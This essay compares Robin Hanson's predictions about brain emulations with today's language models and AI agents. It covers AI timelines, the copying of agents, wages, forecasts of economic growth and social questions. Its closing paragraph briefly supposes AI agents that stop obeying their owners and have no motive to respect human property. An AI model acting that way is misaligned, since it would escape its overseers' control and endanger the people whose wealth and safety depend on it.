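Hanson's 2016 post defined the rival to brain emulation as "hand-coded algorithms including statistics". Language models fit this definition, because programmers write the training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. If a model developed from today's reaches human level before cheap ems exist, Hanson's premise that emulation would come first will have failed by his own definition, and he could not defend it by calling trained networks a third kind of machine.

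Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress apply much better to programs that people design piece by piece than to programs produced by training. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that a system with 100,000 pieces is not simple, and that if intelligence is like this, people will improve it in many small steps. He may be right that a mind needs an enormous number of tricks, but nobody had to discover the tricks in a language model one at a time, because training produced them. A single general method can supply thousands of specialised tools. McCluskey had warned of something like this when he wrote that one successful method could make slow progress in the others irrelevant.

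Hanson could reply that training has not found all the tools. The best agent still failed on more than half of the freelance projects, and the missing tools may be the ones that take centuries to find. But he would need to explain why the share of projects the best agent can complete rose so quickly.

Hanson saw earlier than most people that engineers could reproduce a mind's abilities without understanding them, by copying from a system that already had them. He expected them to copy the brain's structure, but AI developers instead trained neural networks on what brains had produced, mostly text, which already existed in huge quantities and cost little to collect. By the 2008 roadmap's definitions, a language model at best simulates the people whose writing it learned from and does not emulate any of them.

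The writers at MIRI and FHI look likely to be right that human-level AI will come before brain emulation, but the spillover from brain research that worried them most has contributed little so far. Recent progress has come much more from computing power and training data than from neuroscience. A language model is neuromorphic only in the weak sense that its parts are very simplified neurons.

Bostrom feared that engineers could build neuromorphic AI without understanding how it worked. The same concern applies to language models, though they are hard to understand because their contents come from training rather than from copied brain parts.

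Yudkowsky's picture of a small team pulling far ahead through a few deep insights has not come true either. Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on a combined index of benchmarks, and that Google had new models too. That looks more like the crowded race Hanson described in 2008, although he was thinking of firms that make ems.

### Em results that need only copying

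Anyone who owns an AI agent and enough computers can run thousands of copies of it, and Hanson's economic conclusions about ems depend mostly on the ability to copy them in the same way. In his 2016 critique of Hanson's book for Econlib, Caplan argued that ems and general AIs would differ only modestly in practice, because employers would choose robot-like people to emulate. He called it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religion. On his view, anything in the book that is true of ems as workers should be roughly true of AI agents, though this is easier to accept for some results than for others.

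Of the results that Hanson listed for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the one about very low wages applies most directly to AI agents. In the invented example, a copy of the contract lawyer cost $5,000 a year in loan repayments and energy, and she would accept a copy only if it earned more than that. An AI agent doesn't require a surplus for itself, so on the same hardware it costs $5,000 a year plus whatever its developer can charge. Em wages fell because enough ems were willing to work for little, but the price of an AI agent depends on how many firms can make a good one. If several developers offer equally good AI lawyers, competition will push the charge down, but if one developer's is much better than the rest, its price can stay close to what a human lawyer costs.

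As Hanson's 1998 growth model shows, human wages fall only if machines replace workers instead of helping them. Much of today's AI seems to help them, with a person directing and checking its work. The record so far supports Hanson's 2008 prediction that hand-built AI, with its uneven abilities, would replace people gradually. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) likewise expects no laboratory milestone that "will suddenly put us all out of work". He still takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and thinks future jobs will be radically different.

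AI agents already closely resemble Hanson's spurs, the em copies that exist for one short task. An agent typically starts from the same trained model each time, does its task and stops. The work doesn't change the trained model unless the developer later trains it on the records, just as the original em learns nothing from its spur's work. An AI agent also never needs sleep or leisure, so its owner gets the same saving that makes spurs worthwhile.

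A company can also finish some research very quickly if it can divide the work among enough copies, even if no copy thinks faster than the others. The Navier–Stokes agents, for example, did 880,000 agent-hours of work in less than four days, which would have taken a single agent about a century of continuous work. Hanson's fast managers, however, depend on a single mind running faster, which extra copies do not provide.

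Hanson's prediction of dense cities is more doubtful for AI agents. Ems would crowd together because human minds find delays in conversation awkward. AI agents can exchange written messages, and delays are not awkward for them. Their owners still want the chips for one job close together, but have less reason to put most of the world's chips in a few cities.

### Does fast growth carry over?

Hanson's growth formulas apply to AI agents as well as to ems, provided the agents can do a human's job. Forecasts of how much AI will speed up growth differ enormously. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collected several by AI company staff and gave their own for advanced economies. A doubling time makes them easier to compare with Hanson's:

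| Forecast | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas, for the next 10–15 years | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | 5–7 years |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, essayist | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less |
| Sholto Douglas, researcher at Anthropic | 100% | 1 year |
| Hanson, for an em economy | about 410,000% | 1 month |

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but that economic growth will follow with long and variable lags. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and point out that even Anthropic's economic model produces it only in an "extreme" scenario. By contrast, Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that the economist Anton Korinek, who leads research at Anthropic, has warned that fully automating AI research could set off a growth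 explosion within three years.

The economist Charles Jones gives the most useful explanation of the gap. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Tasks depend on each other, so the ones that people still do hold back the rest. Suppose a product takes ten equal steps and AI makes nine of them instant. Each worker can then produce ten times as much, but improving the AI further at those nine steps doesn't help, because the last step takes as long as before. Jones thinks such weak links will slow AI's effects, perhaps for decades. If AI eventually removed nearly all of them, growth in US income per person could exceed 5% a year, compared with a steady 2% over the past 150 years.

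An em could do any mental task that the person it was copied from could do, so Hanson could go straight from the first cheap ems to an economy in which machines replace nearly all workers. AI agents have uneven abilities, and his forecast of very fast growth applies to them only once they can do almost everything, including the physical work of building factories and power stations. Ems would also need bodies and factories, so the physical limits are much the same in both cases.

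Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two professions remain divided because they start from different beliefs about the world as well as about AI. Hanson fits neither side, because he expects human-level AI much later than most people in the industry do, but expects far faster economic growth after it arrives than even they predict.

### Results that need a human mind

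The social half of the book is much harder to apply to AI agents, because Hanson forecast ems' religion, friendships and politics from what people are like. Training on human text lets an AI write as if it had human feelings, but does not give it a childhood, a family or a fear of death, and its goals depend largely on how its developer trained it.

Ems would also stay much the same for long enough to develop customs and laws, because nobody could redesign them. Trained networks are also difficult to understand from the inside, but developers can retrain them, and new ones come out every few months, so there may never be a settled population of AI agents for someone like Hanson to describe. An old AI model loses its users when a newer one replaces it, while an em would work until her mind became too hard to adapt.

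A few popular models may do most of the work, as Hanson expected copies of a few hundred people to do. Unlike the members of Hanson's clans, copies of a model have no savings to pool, and the company that owns the model decides what they do.

Hanson thinks it matters less than many people believe whether our descendants are human or artificial. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that human values have changed enormously over history, and that he couldn't assure anyone that human descendants would keep ours. He expected the first AIs to suit human purposes because people would build them as their agents. Their values might drift later, but so might those of ems or our grandchildren. This is a reply to people who would trust any future as long as human minds ran it. It is less reassuring to anyone who worries about the first few years, when an em would start with a person's values and an AI would have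 only those its training had given it.

Ordinary people would most miss the protection for their property that Hanson's forecast offered. Ems who hoped to retire would have a reason to respect human wealth, but AI agents have no savings or retirement to protect. As long as the agents obey their owners, the owners receive their earnings, much as in the world of loyal AIs that Hanson contrasted with ems in 1994. People who own chips and AI companies could then become very rich, which would strengthen his earlier advice to hold assets as well as a job. If the agents stopped obeying, they would lack the ems' retirement motive for respecting human property.
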